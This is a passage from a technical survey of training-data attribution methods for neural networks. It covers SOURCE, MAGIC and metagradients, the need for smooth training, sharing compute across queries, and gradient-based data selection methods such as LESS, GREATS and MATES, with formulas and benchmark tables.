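Following an effect through later steps does improve predictions over short periods. Liu and Li swapped one batch's gradient for another's in small image classifiers trained with AdamW, then ranked the swaps by the largest change in loss over the next 12 steps. On two networks, their full estimate had rank correlations of 0.888 and 0.762 with the true changes, compared with 0.545 and 0.566 for the exact change after one step. A version that did not follow the effect through later steps reached 0.755 and 0.668, so following it accounted for only part of the gain.

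The advantage may not last over longer training. In the further-training tests in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, first-order estimates were sometimes good at first but got worse as training continued. Influence functions stayed accurate for longer, but were never as accurate as the first-order estimates at their best.

Following an effect for one more step is worthwhile only if it adds more information than error. With a low learning rate, or for examples used near the end of training, it can make sense to follow the effect to the end of the run. At higher rates, following it for fewer steps can give a more accurate ranking, as Deng and colleagues found when they used the scores to choose training data. But a score that stops after ten steps estimates the effect at that point, and later training may still reverse it.

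## Can the full long-run effect be computed at an affordable cost?

To follow an example's effect exactly through every later training step, researchers need the parameters from each step, so for years they did this only for small networks. Two newer methods avoid storing all the parameters. SOURCE summarises long stretches of training with averages from a few checkpoints. MAGIC keeps the calculation exact and recomputes the missing parameters as needed.

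### How SOURCE shortens the calculation

Bae and colleagues cut a run into a few segments and assume that, within each one, the gradients and the Hessian keep the same average. Take a segment of $K$ steps with average learning rate $\bar\eta$. An example $z$ has the same chance of being in the batch at every step, so on average each step's use of it pushes the parameters by $\bar\eta \bar g / n$, where $\bar g$ is its average gradient and $n$ is the number of training examples. In a direction of curvature $\sigma$, every later step shrinks the earlier pushes by a factor of $1 - \bar\eta\sigma$. By the end of the segment they add up to

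$$\frac{\bar\eta \bar g}{n}\big[1 + (1-\bar\eta\sigma) + \dots + (1-\bar\eta\sigma)^{K-1}\big] \approx \frac{\bar g}{n} \cdot \frac{1 - e^{-\bar\eta K \sigma}}{\sigma}$$

If the series continued forever, the factor multiplying $\bar g/n$ would be $1/\sigma$, as in the influence function. Stopping after $K$ steps changes this factor substantially in flat directions. The table shows the two factors for 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1.

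| Curvature | SOURCE | Influence function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 6.32 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 9.52 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 9.95 | 1,000 |

In the flattest directions, SOURCE's factor approaches 10, the learning rate times the number of steps. TracIn's total is also 10, because it adds up the pushes with no fading. The influence function gives 1,000 because it assumes that training ran long enough to settle.

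People who use influence functions usually limit such large values by adding a constant, called damping, to the curvature, and they often have to tune it by trial and error. SOURCE's factor behaves much like $1/(\sigma + \lambda)$ with $\lambda = 1/(\bar\eta K)$, so the length of training sets the damping. With one segment, SOURCE is roughly an influence function with damping $\lambda$.

The full method has four steps:

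1. Divide the saved checkpoints among the segments. Bae and colleagues mostly used six checkpoints and three equal segments, for the early, middle and late parts of training.
2. In each segment, average the Hessian and the gradient of $z$ over the checkpoints, and note the average learning rate and the number of steps.
3. Calculate how far the pushes from $z$ have moved the parameters by the end of each segment.
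4. Reduce each of these shifts by the fading over all later segments, add them up, and take the dot product with the query's gradient at the final model.

Written for segments $1$ to $L$, the score is

$$\mathrm{SOURCE}(z, q) = \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla \ell(\theta_T, q)^{\top} \sum_{j=1}^{L} \bar S_L \cdots \bar S_{j+1}\, (I - \bar S_j)\, \bar H_j^{-1} \bar g_j, \qquad \bar S_j = e^{-\bar\eta_j K_j \bar H_j}$$

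The matrix $\bar S_j$ replaces the propagation product for a whole segment. If training had two stages with different data, an example from the first stage gets only that stage's term, reduced by how much its effect fades during the second stage. The influence function can't separate the stages in this way.

SOURCE needs the learning rates, the number of steps and the intermediate checkpoints, but not a record of which batch contained $z$, because it estimates the average effect over random batches.

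The Hessian is still too large to write out, so Bae and colleagues approximate it with EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately. For every layer, it builds two small matrices, one from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs, and uses them to estimate the curvature in each direction. These estimates are never negative, which keeps the exponentials from growing without bound but also prevents SOURCE from representing effects that grow during training. With AdamW, SOURCE treats each parameter's scaling as constant within a segment, so unlike AdamW-influence, it doesn't track an example's effect through the running averages.

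With six checkpoints, SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as an influence function that also uses EK-FAC. A faster version averages the parameters within each segment and then computes the gradients and curvature once per segment, which takes about three times as much computation as the influence function. Bae and colleagues warn that the averages may describe pretraining poorly, since gradients and curvature can change drastically during it. Using more segments would help but would take more computation.

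### SOURCE against TracIn and influence functions

The clearest comparison comes from a small network trained on about a tenth of Fashion-MNIST. The table shows the LDS when the query is the model's margin in favour of the correct class. Each subset contained half the data, and the results of retraining were averaged over several seeds.

| Method | Scores from one model | Scores averaged over ten models |
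|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| HYDRA | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TracInCP | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE, cheaper version | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

TracInCP and SOURCE each used six checkpoints, so the gap between TracInCP's 0.20 and SOURCE's 0.46 comes mainly from how each method used them. Averaging over ten models barely helped TracInCP, which suggests that its errors were not mainly noise from a single run. HYDRA, which leaves out the Hessian, did no better than TracInCP.

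SOURCE's advantage should be larger when training stops early, since influence functions assume convergence. To test this, Bae and colleagues corrupted 30% of the labels or target values in two datasets and trained for only three epochs. Influence functions now did worse than TracInCP, and SOURCE did best. With linear models, the gap between SOURCE and influence functions narrowed as training went on, as the formula predicts.

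In the two-stage test, a model was trained first on digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then on digits rotated by 30 degrees. The task was to predict how removing images from the first stage would affect the final model's predictions for the 30-degree digits. SOURCE again did well against the other methods, as it did in a similar test that started with photographs, cartoons and sketches and ended with art paintings. In these early-stopping and two-stage tests, SOURCE's scores from one model were usually more accurate than the other methods' scores averaged over ten models.

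On CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network, another method had a higher LDS than SOURCE when the scores came from ten models. But when Bae and colleagues removed the training images ranked highest for a test image and retrained, SOURCE's rankings led to more misclassifications than the other methods' rankings, including on CIFAR-10.

Some of the error in both SOURCE and influence functions comes from EK-FAC. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) start from the EK-FAC answer and improve it over a few hundred iterations, where the usual iterative method may need thousands. On a convolutional network, this raised the LDS of influence functions from 0.25 to 0.6 when they averaged the scores over several models. It also improved SOURCE. They found that low-curvature directions were essential for good estimates, which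 fits the idea that training preserves an example's effect mainly in those directions. An influence function's poor result may therefore come more from the curvature estimate than from using only the final model.

### Exact metagradients with MAGIC

MAGIC, the method that Ilyas and Engstrom developed for single-model attribution, gives every training example a weight. A weight of 1 means ordinary training, and a weight of 0 means that the example is absent. Let $f(w)$ be the query loss of a model trained with the list of weights $w$. The derivative of $f$ with respect to these weights is a metagradient, the general name for the derivative of a finished model's output with respect to a choice made before training. If we remove a set $S$ of examples, the predicted rise in query loss is

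$$f(w_{-S}) - f(w) \approx -\sum_{i \in S} \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}$$

where all the weights in $w$ are 1, and $w_{-S}$ sets those in $S$ to 0. The influence score of an example is therefore minus its own derivative.

MAGIC computes the derivative exactly, but its prediction is still a straight-line estimate. For plain SGD it matches the unrolled estimate, so it has the same error in the four-step run. Unlike earlier methods, MAGIC handles other optimizers and much larger models without approximating the Hessian or compressing the gradients.

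*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduced an algorithm called REPLAY. It works backward through the training run, like the algorithm of Hara and colleagues, but it differentiates each complete update, including the running averages if the optimizer is Adam.

The difficulty is getting the earlier states in reverse order. Recording every operation of training would take terabytes even for a small MNIST run. Saving only the parameters and running averages after each step takes less space, but still too much for a large model. REPLAY saves a few of these states and reruns training from them to recover the rest.

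For example, a run of 1,000 steps might save the state at the start of each block of 100. To go backward through the last block, the program reruns it and saves every tenth state, then reruns the last ten steps and saves every state. After working back through those ten, it deletes their states and moves to the ten before. It holds about 30 states at a time instead of 1,000, and the reruns take about three more passes through training. In general, if the program divides each stretch of training into $k$ parts, a run of $T$ steps must store about $k \log_k T$ states and compute about $T \log_k T$ extra steps. The reruns must reproduce the original exactly, so the batch order and any random changes to the images must stay the same.

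### How well MAGIC predicts retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random subsets of the training data and retraining with the same seed. They trained a ResNet-9 image classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for 12 epochs and predicted its loss on 50 test images. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best existing method they tried.

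They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, an open language model with about two billion parameters, on roughly 300,000 examples of instructions and answers. The queries were questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.97 with 1% of the training examples removed, while TRAK and influence functions with EK-FAC did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predicted losses were also about the right size, which the LDS doesn't measure. The other methods' predictions were so far off in scale that Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to plot them together.

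These numbers are not comparable with SOURCE's 0.46 on Fashion-MNIST. The SOURCE test removed half the data and averaged over seeds, whereas this one removed 1% and kept the seed fixed, which eliminates the noise that limits the LDS. A fixed seed also favours MAGIC over TRAK, because MAGIC differentiates the same run it has to predict, while TRAK is designed to predict the average over many runs. Ilyas and Engstrom tested only the fixed-seed case.

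The experiments of Deng and colleagues did not show whether the linear approximation or the approximate Hessian caused most of the error. MAGIC also uses a linear approximation, yet its predictions were nearly perfect after 600 steps of training at an ordinary learning rate. This suggests that the linear approximation is not always the main source of error. But the two studies measured different things, and Ilyas and Engstrom had chosen a training procedure that suits linear predictions.

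Accuracy falls as more data is removed, because the straight-line prediction starts from the full dataset and the true loss curves away from it. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment on CIFAR-10 with a similar network, in which exact metagradients had an LDS of 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. On a language model fine-tuned on short children's stories, the LDS stayed above 0.99 in both cases. That run lasted only 256 steps at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, so the model hardly changed and was easier to predict.

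For groups of identical examples, the error can be much larger than the LDS suggests. In the four-step run, exact metagradients predict that removing all four copies would raise the loss by 0.016, but the actual increase is 0.498.

MAGIC uses 3 to 5 times as much compute per query as training the model. On CIFAR-10, a query took about 15 minutes on one A100 processor, and Ilyas and Engstrom report that TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower for a single query. With many queries, MAGIC becomes the slower method because it needs a new backward pass for each one. 1,000 queries would use as much compute as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs, while the compute for TRAK and EK-FAC hardly grows.

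With that much computation, MAGIC scores every training example. Someone who suspects one document, or one group of documents, can retrain once without it, using the same seed, and measure the true effect. Metagradients become worthwhile when nobody knows in advance which of thousands of examples to suspect. *GUILD* (2026), for instance, uses MAGIC to estimate how changing the weight of each recorded demonstration would affect a robot's performance, and uses those estimates to guide the collection of new demonstrations.

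### Why training has to be smooth

Even an exact metagradient can fail to predict the effect of removing an example. In the earlier example with two valleys, the step on $z$ moved $\theta$ across the ridge at 0. If $z$ has weight $w$, that step ends at $-0.05 + 0.1w$. The run then finishes at 1 with a query loss of 0 if $w$ is clearly above 0.5, and at −1 with a loss of 2 if $w$ is clearly below it. The metagradient is almost zero at $w = 1$, because a small reduction in the weight barely changes the final loss, and about −1,400 at $w = 0.5$. Neither value predicts that removing $z$ raises the query loss by 2.

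Training is smooth with respect to the weights if the metagradient changes only gradually as the weights change. Formally, a function $f$ is $\beta$-smooth at $w$ if, for every other $w'$,

$$\|\nabla f(w) - \nabla f(w')\| \le \beta\, \|w - w'\|$$

When $\beta$ is small, doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles its effect, so a straight line predicts the effect well. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training procedures are often far from smooth, and that their metagradients can be infinite.

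Checking the formal definition would mean trying every possible $w'$, so they use a test that needs only three training runs. They choose a random direction in which to alter the training data, and train once on the original data, once after a small change in that direction and once after a change twice as large. Call the resulting parameters $\theta^{(0)}$, $\theta^{(1)}$ and $\theta^{(2)}$. If training is smooth, a parameter that increased between the first two runs should usually increase again between the last two. The score is

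$$\frac{\sum_i d_i\, \operatorname{sign}\big(\theta^{(1)}_i - \theta^{(0)}_i\big)\, \operatorname{sign}\big(\theta^{(2)}_i - \theta^{(1)}_i\big)}{\sum_i d_i}, \qquad d_i = \big|\theta^{(2)}_i - \theta^{(0)}_i\big|$$

The score is 1 if every parameter keeps moving the same way. A parameter that moves away and comes all the way back is a clear case of roughness, but it has $d_i = 0$ and so gets no weight. Even so, procedures with higher scores proved much easier to improve with metagradients.

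Engstrom and colleagues then varied the design of a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10. Scaling down the network's final output was especially important, as was moving batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer, from after the activation function to before it. Wider networks and the choice of batch size also made a difference. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the best ones.

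Adam can make the metagradient explode because it divides by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. The slope of a square root becomes infinite at zero, so the problem arises for parameters whose gradients have all been tiny. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore add a small constant inside the root, $10^{-6}$ for Gemma-2B and $10^{-8}$ for GPT-2.

They also describe a simpler remedy, which is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point. The rest of training is then smooth enough, but the calculation omits the effects examples had in those first steps. If the early peak that Wang and colleagues found in language-model training is real, this leaves out some of the most influential data.

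The need for smoothness limits which models MAGIC can be used on. A developer who plans ahead can choose a smooth training procedure and accept a small loss of accuracy. But a model already trained in the usual way may not be smooth, and retraining it more smoothly produces a different model.

### Sharing the cost among many queries

MAGIC's backward pass can start from the summed gradients of several queries, and each training example then receives the sum of its scores for those queries. Attributing average performance on a benchmark to training examples therefore takes only one backward pass, however many questions the benchmark has.

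Chen and colleagues use this to estimate separate scores for many queries from fewer passes. Each pass gives every training example's score for one chosen mix of queries. They then approximate each query's list of scores by the closest combination of the measured lists.

Finding that combination requires the dot product of each measured list with the query's own list, but the query's list is unknown. A calculation that runs forward through training can give this dot product without it. The calculation finds how the final parameters would change if every example's weight shifted in proportion to its measured score. The dot product of that change with the query's gradient equals the dot product of the two lists. Each backward pass therefore also needs one forward calculation, which serves all the queries.

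The choice of mixes depends on the goal. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the lengths of the score vectors differed by more than eight orders of magnitude, and the longest quarter accounted for over 99% of the total squared length. A method called MAGE measures the mixes that should capture most of this total, so it reproduces the large scores very accurately but provides little information about the other queries. SPELL weights all queries about equally, which suits the LDS because it averages over them equally.

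The table gives the LDS for 500 queries with 1% of the training data removed. "Single queries" means that each pass measured one query, and the method estimated the rest from those measurements.

| Backward passes | CIFAR-10 | Children's stories |
|---|---|---|
| 50, single queries | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 50, mixes chosen by SPELL | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100, single queries | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 100, mixes chosen by SPELL | 0.45 | 0.55 |
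| 500, one for each query | 0.91 | 0.995 |

SPELL with 50 passes did about as well as 100 passes on single queries, so it roughly halved the computation needed for that accuracy. But a tenth of the full computation gave less than half of the full accuracy. The loss comes from sharing passes among queries, since exact metagradients predicted the effects well even for the queries with the smallest scores. Chen and colleagues compared SPELL only with other ways of choosing the passes, so the experiments don't show whether 50 passes are a better use of computing time than SOURCE or influence functions.

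The norm of a query's gradient, which takes little compute to calculate, predicted the norm of its vector of scores almost perfectly. A user can therefore check in advance how much the score norms vary across a set of queries, and decide whether to run a separate full pass for each of a few queries.

Another way to save computation is to differentiate through a shorter stretch of training. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) applies metagradients to bigger models and datasets by dividing training into a few segments instead of differentiating through the whole run. If the segments are differentiated separately, the metagradients miss effects that carry over from one segment to the next.

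### Choosing a method

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods on the same task. Bergson is an open-source library from the research group EleutherAI that includes the first public versions of MAGIC and SOURCE. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times on subsets of the data and averaged the LDS over 50 queries. TrackStar is an influence-function method that compresses gradients to handle very large training sets.

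| Method | LDS |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 |

The ranking matches how closely each method follows the actual run. But Bergson's training program can leave examples out without changing the order of the data. If the retrained models shared a seed in this way, the test favoured MAGIC over methods that estimate an average over runs. The comparison did not include TracIn.

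Quirke and colleagues advise using the method closest to full unrolling that time and computing resources allow. They make an exception for models such as Llama and Qwen, whose developers release only the final parameters, because outsiders can unroll their own fine-tuning of these models but not the original training. For large numbers of queries they suggest influence functions with a reusable store of gradients, or TrackStar if the training set is also very large. They consider full unrolling most appropriate when the exact ranking matters, for example when filtering dangerous biological knowledge out of training data.

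They tried this last use on a model with 7 billion parameters, whose original training data had been strongly filtered. They fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, mostly related to biosecurity, and used MAGIC to score each token by how much it improved the model's answers to biosecurity questions. To reduce computation, they trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of parameters added to the model. Retraining without the top-scoring 10% of tokens raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10% at random. MAGIC can therefore work at this scale, at least for fine-tuning and a single combined query. The experiment did not compare MAGIC with attribution methods that need less computation, which might have found many of the same tokens.

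The table below lists the main methods. Its LDS figures come from three experiments: Fashion-MNIST (Bae and colleagues), GPT-2 (Quirke and colleagues) and CIFAR-10 with 500 queries (Chen and colleagues). Only figures with the same label are comparable. The results for SGD-influence and data value embedding come from earlier tests that used other measures.

| Method | What it stores | Cost of a new query | Are later steps included? | Measured accuracy |
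|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracInCP | A few checkpoints | A gradient at each checkpoint, compared with all training gradients | No | Fashion-MNIST 0.20 |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | The final model and a summary of its curvature | One gradient, adjusted for curvature and compared with all training gradients | Only by assuming that training converged | Fashion-MNIST 0.30; GPT-2 0.26 |
| SOURCE | About six checkpoints and summaries of their curvature | About six times the influence function's | Yes, through averages | Fashion-MNIST 0.46; GPT-2 0.39 |
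| SGD-influence | The parameters and batch for every step | One backward pass through the run | Yes, for SGD | Kendall's tau of 0.45 to 0.75 on very small networks |
| Data value embedding | A compressed vector for each use of an example | One dot product per vector | Yes, with approximate curvature | Spearman correlation of 0.82 for dropping an image from the last epoch |
| MAGIC | A small number of saved states and a record of the batches | 3 to 5 training runs | Yes | GPT-2 0.98; CIFAR-10 0.91 |
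| SPELL | The same as MAGIC, plus the measured lists of scores | A tenth to a fifth of MAGIC's backward passes, plus forward calculations | Yes, but with scores estimated from mixes | CIFAR-10 0.34 to 0.45 |

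## When is a score that looks only one step ahead good enough for choosing data?

MAGIC uses the equivalent of several training runs to score the examples for one query. People choosing training data can often use far less compute, because the examples they keep only have to be better on the whole than the ones they leave out.

TracIn's formula suggests a simple way to choose training data. A developer who wants a model to answer legal questions, for instance, can use a few solved questions as the query. At any point in training, the candidate example whose gradient has the largest dot product with the query's gradient should lower the query loss most in the next step. But these gradients depend on the model's parameters, which depend on the data already used in training. TracIn computes its scores from a finished run, while the developer has to choose the data before the run starts.

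### LESS

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, get round this with a short warm-up run:

1. Fine-tune the model on a random 5% of the candidates for four epochs, training only a LoRA adapter and saving a checkpoint after each epoch.
2. At each checkpoint, compute the update that Adam would make for each candidate, using the running averages from the warm-up. Call it $\Gamma(\theta_i, z)$.
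3. Compute the query's ordinary gradient at the same checkpoints, and compress all these vectors to 8,192 numbers by random projection.
4. Score every candidate, then train the real model on the top 5%.

With $\bar\eta_i$ as the average learning rate in epoch $i$, the score is

$$\mathrm{LESS}(z, q) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \bar\eta_i\, \cos\big(\nabla \ell(\theta_i, q),\; \Gamma(\theta_i, z)\big)$$

Cosine similarity replaces TracIn's dot product because the loss averages over an answer's tokens, and long answers tend to have smaller gradients. Selecting data by dot product therefore favoured short answers, and models trained on that data did markedly worse.

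The candidates were about 270,000 instructions with answers, and the query sets were small. The set for TydiQA, a test of reading comprehension in nine languages, had one example per language. The other tests were BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and MMLU. Each cell gives the test score after training on a random 5% of the candidates, on the 5% that LESS chose, and on all the candidates.

| Model | MMLU | TydiQA | BBH |
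|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 46.5 / 50.2 / 51.6 | 52.7 / 56.2 / 54.0 | 38.9 / 41.5 / 43.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 53.4 / 54.0 / 54.5 | 53.0 / 54.6 / 54.3 | 47.0 / 50.6 / 50.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.0 / 61.8 / 60.4 | 56.9 / 60.3 / 57.7 | 54.5 / 56.0 / 53.0 |

LESS beat random selection in all nine cases, by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and beat the full dataset in five. Mistral also did better on BBH when trained on a random 5% of the data than on all of it, so some of the advantage over the full dataset may come from training on less data.

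The warm-up seems to matter a lot. When Xia and colleagues took the gradients from the original Llama 2 7B instead, the average score over the three tests fell from 49.3 to 46.2, barely above the 46.0 for random selection. The missing warm-up may not explain the whole drop, because that version also used plain gradients, as no Adam averages were available.

### Later comparisons

Other researchers tested LESS in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), choosing 10,000 examples from 200,000 for each of seven tasks. LESS averaged 44.2, compared with 42.2 for a random choice balanced across sources and 46.4 for RDS+, a method that compares the model's internal activations and needs no gradients. LESS had the best score on TydiQA but one of the worst on a coding test, where it scored 19.6 against 27.9 for the balanced random choice.

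In the original LESS experiments, an activation-based method did worse than random selection on all three tests. It used only the last token's activations, whereas RDS+ takes a weighted average of the activations of all tokens. Ivison and colleagues also had a pool of 5.8 million examples, but computing LESS gradients for all of it was beyond their budget.

*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) separates the score from the rule that uses it to choose examples. LESS keeps the candidates with the highest score on any part of the query. This rule often did poorly, and on three of five tasks it led to the highest query loss of all the rules tested. With small budgets, going through the query examples in turn and picking the most similar remaining candidate for each usually worked better. Under LESS's rule, a few query examples can probably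 account for most of the selection.

They also sorted the candidates into ten bands by similarity to the query and trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each band. With LESS gradients, the query loss rose steadily from the closest band to the farthest. With RDS+ or a separate text-embedding model, the relationship between similarity and query loss was weak. Yet in the closest band, the text embeddings gave better scores than LESS on four of the five tasks, despite a much higher query loss.

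LESS is good at lowering the loss on the query, which is what its formula is designed to do. But a lower loss doesn't always mean better answers, as Xia and colleagues had already warned. The benefit also shrinks as the budget grows, and Nayak and colleagues found that random subsets often matched the popular selection methods.

If only a rough ranking is needed, gradients that take even less compute may be enough. *LESSER* (2026) uses gradients from the output layer alone and reports results competitive with LESS after fine-tuning, although its scores tracked the fall in query loss somewhat less closely.

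### Choosing within each batch

LESS selects data once, before the main training begins. *GREATS* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) selects data at every training step, so it needs no warm-up. At each step, it draws a large batch of candidates and trains on the subset that should lower the query loss most.

Taking the candidates with the highest TracIn scores could fill the batch with near copies. GREATS instead picks one example at a time and adjusts the remaining scores after each pick. If $S$ is the set picked so far, the score of a candidate $z$ is

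$$\eta_t\, \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_t, q) \;-\; \eta_t^2\, \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)^{\top} H_q \sum_{z' \in S} \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z')$$

The left-hand term is the one TracIn uses. The right-hand term lowers the score of a candidate that pushes the parameters in the same direction as examples already in the batch.

Suppose the query loss is $\tfrac12(a-1)^2 + \tfrac12(b-0.8)^2$, both parameters start at zero, the learning rate is 0.5, and the batch holds two examples. Two identical candidates have gradient (−1, 0), and a third has gradient (0, −1). TracIn scores each copy 0.5 and the third candidate 0.4, so ranking by TracIn selects both copies. In GREATS, selecting one copy lowers the other's score to 0.25, so GREATS selects the third candidate next. If the step adds the two gradients, the query loss falls by 0.65 with the GREATS pair, compared with 0.5 with the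 two copies.

In a check on GPT-2, the correction brought the predicted changes in loss closer to the real ones. Another version needs less compute because it ignores the Hessian and uses the dot product between the candidates' gradients.

*Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026) tested GREATS against Loom, the paper's own method, which matches each example's gradient against those of the rest of its batch. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's average score on four tasks after fine-tuning on data with different shares of corrupted answers.

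| Corrupted answers | No selection | GREATS | Loom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.20 | 54.58 | 56.53 |
| 20% | 51.10 | 52.70 | 55.40 |
| 40% | 47.35 | 50.10 | 53.30 |

With clean data, GREATS hardly helped. Its advantage grew with corruption, and at 20% corruption only 9.8% of the examples it chose were corrupted. It reached ordinary training's final score in 12% fewer steps, but selecting examples made each step slower, so it saved only 4% of the time. These figures come from a paper on a competing method, which did better in every row of the results table.

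The GREATS formula assumes SGD. *OPUS* (2026) also looks only one step ahead, but it scores pretraining examples by the update that the optimizer in use would make.

### Measuring the step instead of estimating it

*MATES* (Yu, Das and Xiong, 2024) trains the current model for one step on a single example and records how much the loss falls on a reference task, in this case predicting the last word of a passage. This measures the change in loss directly instead of using the straight-line approximation. The result is TracIn's idealised score for a step that the real training run doesn't take.

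Measuring a whole pretraining corpus this way would take far too long, so the method measures only a sample and trains BERT, a small language model, to predict the result from an example's text. BERT then scores the full corpus, and the method draws 20% of it at random, favouring high scores. After the model being pretrained has trained on that data for 10,000 steps, the process repeats with fresh measurements.

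The measurements go out of date quickly. In a sample of 80,000 examples, the one that was most helpful at step 10,000 ranked about 6,400th at step 20,000. When the researchers trained the predictor at only one checkpoint, the correlation between its scores and new measurements stayed below 0.5 throughout the run. With regular updates, the correlation reached about 0.7.

With 25 billion tokens of web text for training, MATES raised average accuracy over nine tasks from 44.5% to 45.8% for a model with 410 million parameters and from 46.4% to 47.5% for one with 1 billion. Selecting the data took 21.7% of the total computation for the smaller model and 11.5% for the larger. LESS reached only 44.6% on the smaller model and used about 39 times as much computation as training on random data.

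Yu, Das and Xiong derive their measurement from the influence function by replacing retraining to convergence with a single training step. This derivation is weak support for the measurement, since Li, Zhao and colleagues found that one-step effects and influence-function estimates could be almost uncorrelated. The accuracy results are better support because they show that data which helps immediately can also produce a better model tens of thousands of steps later, at least when the scores are updated throughout training.

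### Looking K steps ahead

Between a single step and the whole run there are many possible horizons. Deng and colleagues compared some of them by choosing half or more of each candidate batch according to the estimated effect on the query $K$ steps later. Let $\delta_{t+K+1}(z)$ be the estimated change in the parameters, after those further steps, from leaving $z$ out of step $t$. The score is

$$s_t^{(K)}(z) = \nabla \ell(\theta_t, q)^{\top}\, \delta_{t+K+1}(z)$$

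At $K = 0$ this is the immediate score, the kind GREATS uses before its correction for similar examples. At the largest $K$ it includes the effect through the end of training, as full unrolling does. The query's gradient comes from the current model in every case.

Looking a few steps ahead catches effects that the one-step score misses, such as the one in the house-price example, but each extra step adds error to the estimate.

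Deng and colleagues compared short horizons with the usual full-run method, which is to finish a training run, score the examples and retrain on the best ones. They tested two MNIST networks, with horizons of 10 and 5 steps, and Llama 3.2 1B on two fine-tuning datasets, with a horizon of 2 steps. The short horizons matched or beat the full-run scores in all four settings.

The table gives the results for one of the Llama datasets. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

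| Scores used | All parameters, half kept | All parameters, 80% kept | LoRA, half kept | LoRA, 80% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, full run | 2.152 | 2.175 | 1.955 | 1.910 |
| SGD formula, short horizon | 2.029 | 2.055 | 1.810 | 1.872 |
| AdamW-influence, full run | 1.957 | 1.939 | 1.868 | 1.872 |
| AdamW-influence, short horizon | 1.886 | 1.933 | 1.764 | 1.859 |

The short horizon clearly helped when the program kept half the data. When it kept 80%, the gap between the two AdamW-influence versions was smaller than the variation between runs. TracIn came last in every column, but it also assumed SGD and scored a finished run, so its poor result can't be attributed to its one-step horizon.

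On the fully connected MNIST network, Deng and colleagues tried horizons of 2, 5, 10 and 25 steps at three learning rates:

| Learning rate | Best $K$ | Learning rate × best $K$ |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 5 | 0.05 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 10 | 0.01 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 25 | 0.0025 |

Smaller steps bring smaller errors, so looking further ahead becomes worthwhile. But the best horizon grew only fivefold while the learning rate fell a hundredfold. At the lowest rate, the best horizon was the longest one tried, so a longer one might have done better. All of these horizons are short compared with 20 epochs on this dataset, which take roughly 1,560 steps.

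These experiments don't quite settle whether looking one step ahead is enough, because Deng and colleagues didn't try $K = 0$. The short-horizon and full-run methods they compared also differ in more than their horizons. The short-horizon method scores examples with the model it is training and can change its choices as that model learns, while the full-run method fixes its choices using a different run. $K$ was also tuned on validation data, an advantage the full-run method didn't have. The results show that a longer horizon isn't automatically better, although it can help in short runs or at low learning rates.

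### What good selection says about individual scores

A method can choose data well even if most of its scores are poor. Suppose the true effects and the scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.2, and the effects of different examples simply add up. The scores would then rank two randomly picked examples correctly only 56% of the time. But choosing the highest-scoring examples would still bring a fifth of the gain over random choice that perfect scores would bring. That gain can be worthwhile across thousands of examples, but such scores would be of little use to someone who wants to know whether one particular document caused a fault.

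Deng and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.2 for full-run estimates on the MNIST network over a single epoch at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$. Their selection experiment at that rate ran for 20 epochs, so there is little reason to think that its full-run scores were accurate for individual images.

As in the wrong-label tests, a score can also succeed just by separating bad examples from good ones, even if it ranks the good ones at random. This partly explains the GREATS results with corrupted data. The ten-band experiment by Nayak and colleagues is more informative because it tests whether the query loss follows the score across the whole range. But it measures groups of 500 examples, so errors in individual scores can cancel out.

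Poor selection results don't prove that the scores are wrong, either. LESS can predict the query loss well and still choose data badly because its selection rule takes too many similar examples, or because the query loss is a poor guide to answer quality. Xia and colleagues say that their kind of score doesn't support counterfactual reasoning, so they don't offer it as an estimate of what removing an example would do.

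### Can choosing for immediate gain do harm later?

Developers often fine-tune a model several times, and the best data for today's task may leave the model at a poor starting point for the next one. Suppose the current loss is $\tfrac12(a-1)^2$ and the next task will add $\tfrac12(b-1)^2$. Starting from (0, 0), one batch would move the parameters $(a, b)$ to (0.5, 0.5) and another would move them to (0.5, −0.5). Both lower the current loss from 0.5 to 0.125. But the combined loss, which the next task will use, is 0.25 after the first batch and 1.25 after the second.

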